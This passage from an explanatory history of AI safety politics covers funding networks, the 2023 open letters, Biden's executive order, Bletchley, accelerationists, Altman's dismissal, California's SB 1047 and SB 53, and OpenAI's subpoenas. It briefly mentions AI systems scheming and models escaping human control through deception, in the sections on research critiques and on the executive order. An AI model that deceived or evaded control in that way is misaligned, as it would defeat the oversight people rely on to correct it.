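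Two months later, AI companies faced the same charge. Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were paying about 35% of the cost of six more AI fellows in Senate offices. The American Association for the Advancement of Science ran that programme, which a former Microsoft executive had proposed over dinner. Horizon contributed $150,000. Stretton objected to this arrangement too, comparing it to banks paying the staff of the Banking Committee. Supporters of both programmes replied that Congress had let its technical expertise decline and needed outside help.

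This was ordinary scrutiny of people trying to influence the law. The claims became harsher as others repeated them. Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", although Politico had not used the word "covertly".

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024, went much further the following September. The think tank RAND had received about $16 million from Open Philanthropy, and Cruz gave it two weeks to explain its part in President Biden's executive order on AI and name everyone there who had worked on it. He repeatedly cited Politico's reporting and accused the administration of using AI safety to control what Americans could say. He also wrongly described Open Philanthropy as "the charitable arm of these AI companies", though most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

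Cruz's letter comes closer to an effort to discredit the field, though his main target was the Biden administration. RAND's success in shaping federal policy provoked the letter. A think tank with the same donors and beliefs but no influence would probably not have drawn a senator's attention.

### Habits from a smaller field

Raji also complained that the people in this network were "so homogenous in their ideology". Transformer, although mainly funded by Coefficient Giving, later made a similar criticism. It described safety researchers who live together, date one another and mostly discuss their work among themselves.

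Some of these habits date from when few outsiders would engage with the subject. LessWrong reached nearly everyone interested at the time, and some researchers still publish mainly there. The AI professor David Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities said they avoided ordinary machine-learning venues because everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. The first reason was nearly true in 2012, but it is a poor excuse now that so many students want to join the field.

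As in the early years, the drawback is that errors survive. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour, keep reinventing existing methods. Other researchers have compared studies of "scheming" by AI systems to ape-language research 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into what they saw. These critics take the risk of scheming seriously and want better evidence for it.

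But obscurity is only part of the explanation. AI moves so fast that even a three-month wait for a conference seems long, and machine-learning researchers of all kinds now post papers online before peer review. Since about 2022 the labs have also restricted what their staff can publish, for commercial reasons.

Donor money may have helped the old habits survive. Donors who already accepted the field's arguments paid for separate training programmes and research groups. Without them, the field would have had to seek support from universities and government agencies, whose reviewers would have asked for the usual kinds of evidence.

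The personal ties also lasted, and they mattered more as the field gained money and power. Christiano founded the organisation that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, later split from. He later led safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled such conflicts of interest in good faith. When Karnofsky and Amodei discussed MIRI's strategy in 2013, no reporter would have cared who their friends were. But ten years later Amodei ran Anthropic, Karnofsky was married to its president, and Politico listed the house they had once shared among the links between the company and people advising its regulators.

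## The 2023 open letters and the governments that responded

At the 2013 strategy meeting, Yudkowsky doubted that governments could understand that AI was dangerous. In March 2023, a reporter asked the White House about Yudkowsky's prediction of human extinction, and people in the room laughed. By early November, the president had signed an executive order on AI, and 28 countries had agreed that the most capable models might do catastrophic harm. A new president repealed the order in January 2025, but some of the efforts that governments and companies began in 2023 were still going at the end of 2026.

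### The pause letter

ChatGPT had already made AI a popular subject when OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, became public about a week later. The signatories wanted every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way outsiders could verify. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules.

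The letter raised propaganda and job losses before the possibility that nonhuman minds might replace humanity, and it did not use the word "extinction". It also quoted OpenAI's view that developers might at some point need independent review and limits on the growth of computing power, and added, "That point is now."

In all, 31,810 people signed, but few worked at the leading labs, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). No lab stopped training. Musk signed, then announced a new AI company, xAI, four months later, as Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* points out. This was not the first time he had warned about a race and then entered it.

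### "Literally everyone on Earth will die"

On 29 March Yudkowsky explained in TIME why he had not signed. He thought the letter understated the danger, and that learning to make superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years. He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted governments to track all sales of GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI, and to limit the computing power allowed for any one system, lowering the limit as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large GPU cluster, he wrote, participating countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

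Some readers took this as a call for violence, or even for nuclear strikes. Over the next two days Yudkowsky replied that he had meant accepting the risk of nuclear retaliation, not using nuclear weapons first. He also distinguished the lawful force that backs any treaty from unlawful violence. He didn't expect any government to adopt the plan. His distinctions were fair, but his remark about airstrikes was much easier to quote than his explanation, and Salon was still citing it more than a year later.

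The day after the article appeared, a reporter at a White House press briefing read out its prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (Asher, 2023) identifies the questioner as Peter Doocy of Fox News. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Jean-Pierre laughed, complimented his delivery and thanked him "for the drama". The next reporter apologised for turning to "a little more serious topic", an American journalist detained in Russia.

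Jean-Pierre answered that a "comprehensive process" was under way, using that phrase five times. She also pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, and deals with matters such as civil rights and civil liberties. So the government had started work on AI policy before the warnings became famous, but for reasons other than the risk of extinction.

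Effective altruists were divided about the publicity. In the comments on their forum's copy of the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader was pleased that the warning had reached the White House and hoped for a better ending than in *Don't Look Up*, a film in which politicians dismiss the threat of an approaching comet. Another was alarmed that a prominent member of the community was asking governments to commit to pre-emptive military strikes.

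### The statement on extinction

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris that month, and Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the risks justified government intervention. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. The *Statement on AI Risk* called on the world to treat preventing human extinction from AI as "a global priority", like other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

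More than 350 people in AI signed the statement at first. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both of whom had played down the risk in 2014. Yann LeCun, the third of the best-known deep learning pioneers, did not sign. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that he had avoided "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because it would dilute the message. Leaving out interventions also let the lab leaders sign without promising to do anything, whereas the March letter had asked them to stop their main work.

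Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for people who had admitted their fears only in private. The Center wanted experts to see how many others shared their concern. If he was right about the private fears, obscurity had kept the field from seeing how much support it had. People who thought only a few eccentrics worried about extinction had good reason to keep quiet, and their silence made the belief look more eccentric.

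The statement also gave politicians something respectable to quote. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated it to the European Parliament in September, and Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, repeated it in a speech a week before his AI summit. *Big bang, low bar* notes that by then people were discussing existential risk in the White House and at 10 Downing Street. ChatGPT may explain why governments wanted to talk about AI that year, but it doesn't explain why two leaders used a small non-profit's words to talk about extinction.

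### A warning about success

Some people in the field worried that the outreach had succeeded too early. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the first executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, raised this concern in June. He thought AI that could threaten humanity was probably more than 10 years away, and perhaps more than 20 or 30, but the public was hearing that the danger was urgent, and politicians were staking their reputations on it.

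He asked readers to imagine that by 2028 AI has brought benefits and the ordinary harms its critics predicted, such as bias, but nothing close to extinction. In this scenario, people remember the alarm of 2023 as they remember *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book whose warnings of collapse many came to regard as a false alarm. The real danger might be just beginning then, and leaders who felt foolish about the first warning would be harder to persuade a second time.

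Ó hÉigeartaigh did not think the campaign had been a mistake, since early support might be necessary even if the danger was decades away. He wanted advocates to say plainly that nobody knew the timing, and to stop acting as though they had won. He also wanted them to work with researchers on present harms, who might end up looking right. He expected substantial pushback because most AI researchers probably still disagreed that the risk was serious and imminent.

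One reader replied that AI would keep doing impressive things over the following decade, so few people would conclude that the warnings had been foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted this as a strong counter-argument. Another reader thought impressive and apparently harmless AI would make matters worse, because people would enjoy the benefits and resent anyone who had tried to slow it down.

### The executive order

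Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national defence, to require companies to report on the most powerful models they were developing or planned to develop. Companies had to describe the training, say who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour.

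Until officials set better criteria, the duty applied to any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. A cluster at that limit, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The thresholds targeted future models more than the chatbots people were already using.

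Companies had to inform the government but could carry on training without its permission. This was far less than the March letter had asked for, but the order took up one of the field's own concerns. Its definition of a dangerous model included one that could escape human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", along with models that could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Other parts dealt with jobs, discrimination, consumer protection and privacy.

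### Bletchley and the safety institutes

Two days later, delegates from 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models and mentioned problems in controlling them. The governments that agreed to it, including those of the United States and China, promised to study the risks, develop their own policies and meet again, but accepted no limits on what anyone could build.

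A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* graded the declaration's wording "maybe B+". The declaration did not mention an AI takeover, but the commenter thought the list of countries was very good. In 2012, Muehlhauser had worried that governments would respond to the idea of superintelligence with an arms race. Their first joint response was a conference that China attended. This is some evidence against his fear, although a country can sign a declaration that imposes no obligations and still race.

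The summit's practical results were more useful. According to the ministerial statement *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), participating companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and governments agreed to develop the capacity to do it. At Britain's request, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published safety policies. Bengio agreed to lead an international report on the science of AI safety.

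Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, the first in the world, to test models and do research. The United States announced its own institute the same week, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. Twelve years earlier, perhaps one or two dozen people had worked in the whole field. Now two governments were hiring staff to do similar work.

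### Did talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many researchers and activists disliked the form this attention took. The March letter cited a paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, but all four rejected the letter's emphasis on imagined future minds over the harms that companies were already causing. In June, Nature ran an editorial telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, argued more specifically that talk of hypothetical harms diverts money and legislators' attention.

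The critics had different interests. The editors of Nature thought that talk of extinction helped technology companies avoid regulation, yet Nick Clegg, a senior executive at Meta, also warned against letting speculative dangers crowd out immediate ones. Neither position settles whether the speculative dangers did distract from the immediate ones.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on ordinary people in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first and third included only Americans (3,000 and 4,800 people), and the second included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT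 rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

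In the second experiment, however, the extinction headlines lowered ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a small increase, which was also not significant. The decrease could therefore easily have been chance, and the overall conclusion looks sound.

But the experiments tested individuals' opinions after they had read five headlines. Participants could give every harm a high rating, whereas a legislature has to choose which bills to debate. Participants had also lived through a year of heavy coverage, so any effect on them may have come before the experiments began. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the results count against distraction among individuals, but considers the effects on institutions, funding and expertise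 an open question.

*Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, a forum post from late 2023, examined whether policy and funding had moved away from present harms. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs, and members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and other immediate concerns since June. Funders also continued to support this work. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. Ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

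The Bletchley summit was the critics' best evidence, since three of its four roundtables on risks concerned extreme dangers. The organisers said existing national and international processes were better places to handle bias and misinformation. The post's author worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety side. A few months is also too short to see a change in most foundations' priorities. Still, the claim that the 2023 warnings diverted money or legislation from addressing present harms needs examples, and the critics offered few.

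The emphasis on extinction may have had a different drawback. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public pressure, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. The paper is a sympathetic critique, intended to improve campaigning on AI. In 2012, Hibbard had already suggested starting with jobs and privacy.

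### The accelerationists

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022 as a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. Its name is a play on effective altruism. Salon describes supporters who expect AI to cure diseases, solve the climate crisis and let people settle the universe, and who think regulation would only delay these benefits.

Opponents of a pause argue mainly that delay would also lead to deaths. One reader made this argument in the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He put the risk of ruin at about 1% and thought restrictions might set back life-extending medicine by years or decades, leading to hundreds of millions of deaths or more. Another reader replied that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, enough to justify decades of safety research even if one ignores future generations. A third argued that engineers usually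 learn from failures, so a pause in which nobody builds advanced AI might teach them very little about making it safe.

In the spring, the second reader also dismissed e/acc as a "grifter twitter club" with little support among AI researchers. On 16 October Marc Andreessen, one of Silicon Valley's best-known investors, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He listed "existential risk" among the slogans of what he saw as a long campaign against technology, and named two anonymous e/acc accounts among the movement's "patron saints". He also wrote that deaths AI could have prevented, if nobody had slowed it down, were "a form of murder".

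The insults were a form of opposition. Andreessen's firm invested in AI start-ups and would have had reason to fight regulation even if nobody had warned about extinction. But investors usually lobby against rules without starting a philosophical movement. E/acc took its name and much of its argument from the people it opposed, so it would have made little sense before the public had heard of them.

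### The removal of Sam Altman

A month later, on 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

The OpenAI directors Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before joining CSET, a Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, and McCauley was a trustee of the British half of Effective Ventures. Many people in the industry concluded that people who believed AI could cause human extinction had tried to wreck a successful company. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism.

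The evidence for this is poor. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days during the crisis, said the board had not fired Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm's 2024 review for the company also found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about the safety or speed of OpenAI's work. Sutskever, who had no particular connection with effective altruism, also voted for it. He later testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had written the other directors a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

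Toner and McCauley did care about safety, and they may have minded dishonesty more because of what OpenAI was building. But because the board didn't explain itself, others could suggest a motive for it. Effective altruism was an easy choice, a year after FTX collapsed and a month after Politico described the movement's influence in Washington. Before 2022, most people would not have understood Khosla's reference to it. The field's supporters had also lost the influence over OpenAI's board that Open Philanthropy had considered worth $30 million in 2017.

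### The reversal

Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, which they accused of hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas on AI. Donald Trump repealed it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in an order that also cancelled dozens of Biden's other measures. Republicans had at least as much reason to dislike the sections on discrimination and civil rights as those on dangerous models, and the repeal removed both, so it was not a considered judgment about the risk of extinction from AI.

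The following month France held the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series that had begun at Bletchley. Vice President JD Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He warned against regulation that could stifle the industry, and suggested that large companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from competition. Critics on the left had said much the same about OpenAI in 2023. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement.

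Three days after the speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said national security had for too long been a pretext for censorship and regulation.

Ó hÉigeartaigh correctly expected a backlash, but it came sooner than he feared and for other reasons. The American government changed hands, and the new one had allies who wanted to build AI faster, whereas he had pictured politicians losing faith because AI turned out to be less dangerous than advertised. Meanwhile, the share of Americans who named AI as an extinction risk kept rising in the Existential Risk Observatory's polls. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute's statement supporting a prohibition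 on developing superintelligence, rather than a pause, drew 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised AI companies' claims, still thinks the alarm backfired. He argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026) that predictions of imminent superhuman AI gave the companies free publicity and convinced the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. He also fears a "boy-who-cried-wolf situation" when the real danger comes. His argument depends partly on his belief that current AI is far weaker than the warnings implied, which progress since then has made hard to defend. His point about publicity is stronger, but he gives no way to separate its effect on officials from that of the models themselves.

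### What was left at the end of 2026

The table shows what became of the main proposals and promises of 2023.

| Proposed or begun in 2023 | Outcome by the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Six-month pause in training | No lab paused |
| Duty to report powerful models to the US government | Repealed in January 2025 |
| Pre-release testing by governments | Continued, mostly by voluntary agreement |
| British and American safety institutes | Both renamed in 2025, with more emphasis on security or innovation |
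| International summits | Continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with less emphasis on safety |
| Bengio's scientific report | First full edition in 2025, second in 2026 |

The British institute probably lasted best. It kept most of its work on dangerous capabilities and loss of control under its new name, and was still publishing tests of frontier models in December 2026. The companies' safety policies also remained in place after the summit, and some American states, especially California, later turned parts of them into law.

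In the United States, NIST had agreements to examine major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. The agreements did not cover every frontier lab or require anyone to publish the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Officials decide which models qualify using classified tests of how well a model can carry out or defend against cyberattacks.

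Some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the order Trump had repealed 16 months earlier, but the new one is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service sees it as part of a shift from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. The administration had also made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, a stronger intervention than anything in Biden's order. Trump's tone on AI risk softened somewhat that autumn, after the return to testing. The administration had dismissed the warnings of 2023, but it came back to one of their main recommendations once AI was good enough at hacking to worry its own security agencies.

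## California's AI safety bills and the subpoenas to non-profits

President Biden's executive order made AI companies report on their largest models but did not restrict what they built. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have made the companies take precautions against disasters. The bill came largely from the AI safety field. Its official sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigned for AI regulation. Dan Hendrycks, who had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, advised on the text.

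### What SB 1047 required

The bill applied only to very large models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, the same threshold as in Biden's order, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Companies that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning that they trained it further on additional data, took on the same duties if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds.

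The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

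Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor every year. It had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights, to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and it could not punish employees who reported dangers. The bill did not include the licensing requirement that critics of the field had feared in 2023.

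Only the attorney general could sue developers over these safety duties. If a violation caused death, injury, damage to property or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeated violation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the penalty would be at most $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeated one, and a court could also award damages.

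### The August amendments

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, as Fortune (2024) reported. In August, after months of complaints from industry, Wiener changed it substantially. Calvin lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety's political arm. Wiener dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. He also removed the threat of perjury charges over developers' safety statements. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The companies did not get everything they wanted, since the new version also made them publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions.

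The biggest concession removed the attorney general's power to fine a developer for careless practices even if nothing had gone wrong. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Anthropic asked for this change and argues that it significantly weakened the bill. Brookings also says the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened, which is a slight overstatement because the final text still let the attorney general seek a court order against a violation. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". But according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), the company still worried that the auditing rules would let officials intervene before any harm.

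The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it 30 to 9 the next day, according to the reference article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### The case against the bill

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the venture capital firm Marc Andreessen co-founded, argued in a long legal letter to Wiener two weeks before the amendments that the bill created new liability. The firm said officers would have to swear to the harms a model might reasonably cause. Because nobody can state those harms precisely, it argued, lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable risk, which would make the statements useless. It added that large companies could afford those lawyers more easily than start-ups.

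Supporters replied that ordinary negligence law already required developers to take reasonable care, and that the bill mostly spelled out what that duty meant. Andreessen Horowitz answered that contracts between software companies and their customers usually rule out negligence claims for purely financial losses. That is a fair point about customers, but these contracts do not stop people outside them from suing over injuries, and the bill was mainly about harm to those people.

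The objection about open models was harder to answer. Some developers publish their model weights so that anyone can run and change the model. In a letter from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2024), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that developers would stop doing this if they were liable for what strangers did with their models, and that smaller companies that could not afford to train their own would suffer most. Supporters pointed out that developers would need to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, and would be liable only if their own model had materially contributed to the harm.

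Even so, Brookings conceded that the bill would make open releases harder if a jury might find them careless. It noted that a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Supporters saw this as a reason for care in publishing dangerous models, because developers cannot take them back. Lofgren thought the evidence did not yet justify such caution, and cited a July 2024 federal report that advised monitoring open models without restricting them.

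Opponents also wanted the state to regulate the use of AI rather than its development. Andreessen Horowitz observed that American technology law usually applies when a product reaches consumers, and that building biological weapons and launching large cyberattacks were already crimes. Regulating use works well for many harms, such as those from a biased hiring program. It works less well for mass killing, because another law would not deter someone planning it, while a developer can test for the danger beforehand. Lofgren's objection that reliable tests did not yet exist was stronger. The bill partly allowed for this by requiring reasonable care, which courts could judge against what comparable developers were doing.

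### The campaign

More than 150 organisations and individuals came out against the bill, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Google, Meta, OpenAI, San Francisco's mayor and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. Hinton and Bengio supported it, and Musk gave it a lukewarm endorsement. The tally is a poor guide to public opinion, since 77% of Californians were in favour in polling cited by Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

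Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. It also hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Governor Gavin Newsom, to press for a veto, according to The American Prospect. Y Combinator, Altman's former firm, organised a letter from company founders.

Some of the campaign's claims were false. Andreessen Horowitz said developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for dangerous purposes. At the time, the bill required reasonable assurance, which it expressly distinguished from full or practical certainty. Y Combinator claimed in its letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Perjury in California requires knowingly stating something untrue, so an honest mistake about a model would not have been a crime.

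Other claims were misleading or open to dispute. Andreessen Horowitz argued that early-stage start-ups often spent more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was that several had raised that much from investors, and such funding covers more than one training run. It also said that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of cost. The version it was reading set a threshold for fine-tuning based on the number of computing operations but had no dollar threshold, which the August amendments added.

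The Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li wrote that the shutdown requirement would devastate open-source AI. *Lies and deception*, Lovely's fierce attack on the campaign, calls that false. Brookings is more careful and finds that the wording was ambiguous until Wiener clarified it in August. Lovely does show how claims gained authority as people repeated them. Pelosi cited Li and a letter from members of Congress, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the members in its own letter. Li had not disclosed that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company. The members' letter said that companies would have to follow federal guidance that did not exist, but the bill only told them to consider such guidance. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied for Encode Justice that it was surprising to see a gridlocked Congress obstruct a state that was trying to act.

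Lobbying filings do not suggest that Google or OpenAI spent a huge sum against SB 1047. Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, a record for the company, but $9.75 million of it went to two groups that ran advertisements against bills to make technology companies pay for news (CalMatters, 2024). That left less than $1 million for everything else, and Google mentioned more than 30 bills in its filing. Wiener said of Google's work against his bill, "It was not a tidal wave of activity", and thought most of it had taken place online. OpenAI spent nearly $140,000 on lobbying the state in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026).

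Some of this opposition was dishonest, but the false claims were about a bill, and its supporters could and did answer them in public. There were also jibes at people. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, dismissed a list of the bill's supporters as "EA just doing EA things", referring to effective altruism. That remark mocked a movement for its politics, but it was not a campaign to discredit anyone.

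The companies would probably have fought any law that restricted them this much. Two other bills in the same session, one against discrimination by AI and one to fine social media companies for harming children, had nothing to do with extinction but also met heavy lobbying. Legislators weakened both, and their authors shelved them.

The votes suggest that SB 1047 did better before it was famous. The Senate passed it almost unanimously in May, when few people outside the industry had heard of it. By August, nine senators opposed it. Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict that more attention would help the bill, but its advocates made good progress until investors noticed it, and the investors then sought publicity.

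### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed that there was a problem to solve and that California should not wait for a catastrophe. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting.

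Governor Newsom's objection that SB 1047 covered only the largest models was an argument for a broader law, which hardly any of the bill's opponents wanted. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* says he gave in to industry pressure. That is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from his veto message, and he had signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the previous month.

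Newsom then asked a group of experts, co-led by Li, to recommend a better approach. Wiener drew on their report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main target | Models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue above $500 million |
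| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one | Write, follow and publish one |
| Unreasonably risky models | No release | No such ban |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Every year | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Largest civil penalty | 10% of training cost, or 30% if repeated | $1 million per violation |

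SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing about catastrophic risks and to keep their own promises. A company can still release a model that outsiders consider dangerous if its published plan allows it. Like SB 1047, the law singles out the largest models, which is the feature Newsom had criticised most. His stated objection to SB 1047 therefore mattered less than the burdens Wiener removed. The interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* suggests that SB 53 was more popular because it was less severe, but it still repeats the false claim that SB 1047 would have made companies liable for any harm their models caused.

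Anthropic, which had only cautiously accepted SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 before it passed. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, said it did not oppose SB 53 and had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards". That description is generous, because OpenAI had also written to Newsom that AI labs should have to comply only with federal standards, which would have left the state law with little effect. Andreessen Horowitz still argued that some of California's AI bills might violate the Constitution by interfering with interstate trade.

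### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while legislators were debating SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from some of the people campaigning for the bill. A subpoena is a legal order to provide evidence, and either side in an American lawsuit can send one to outsiders who may have relevant information. OpenAI was defending itself against Musk's suit over its plan to become a more conventional company. According to Particle News, at least seven non-profits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas.

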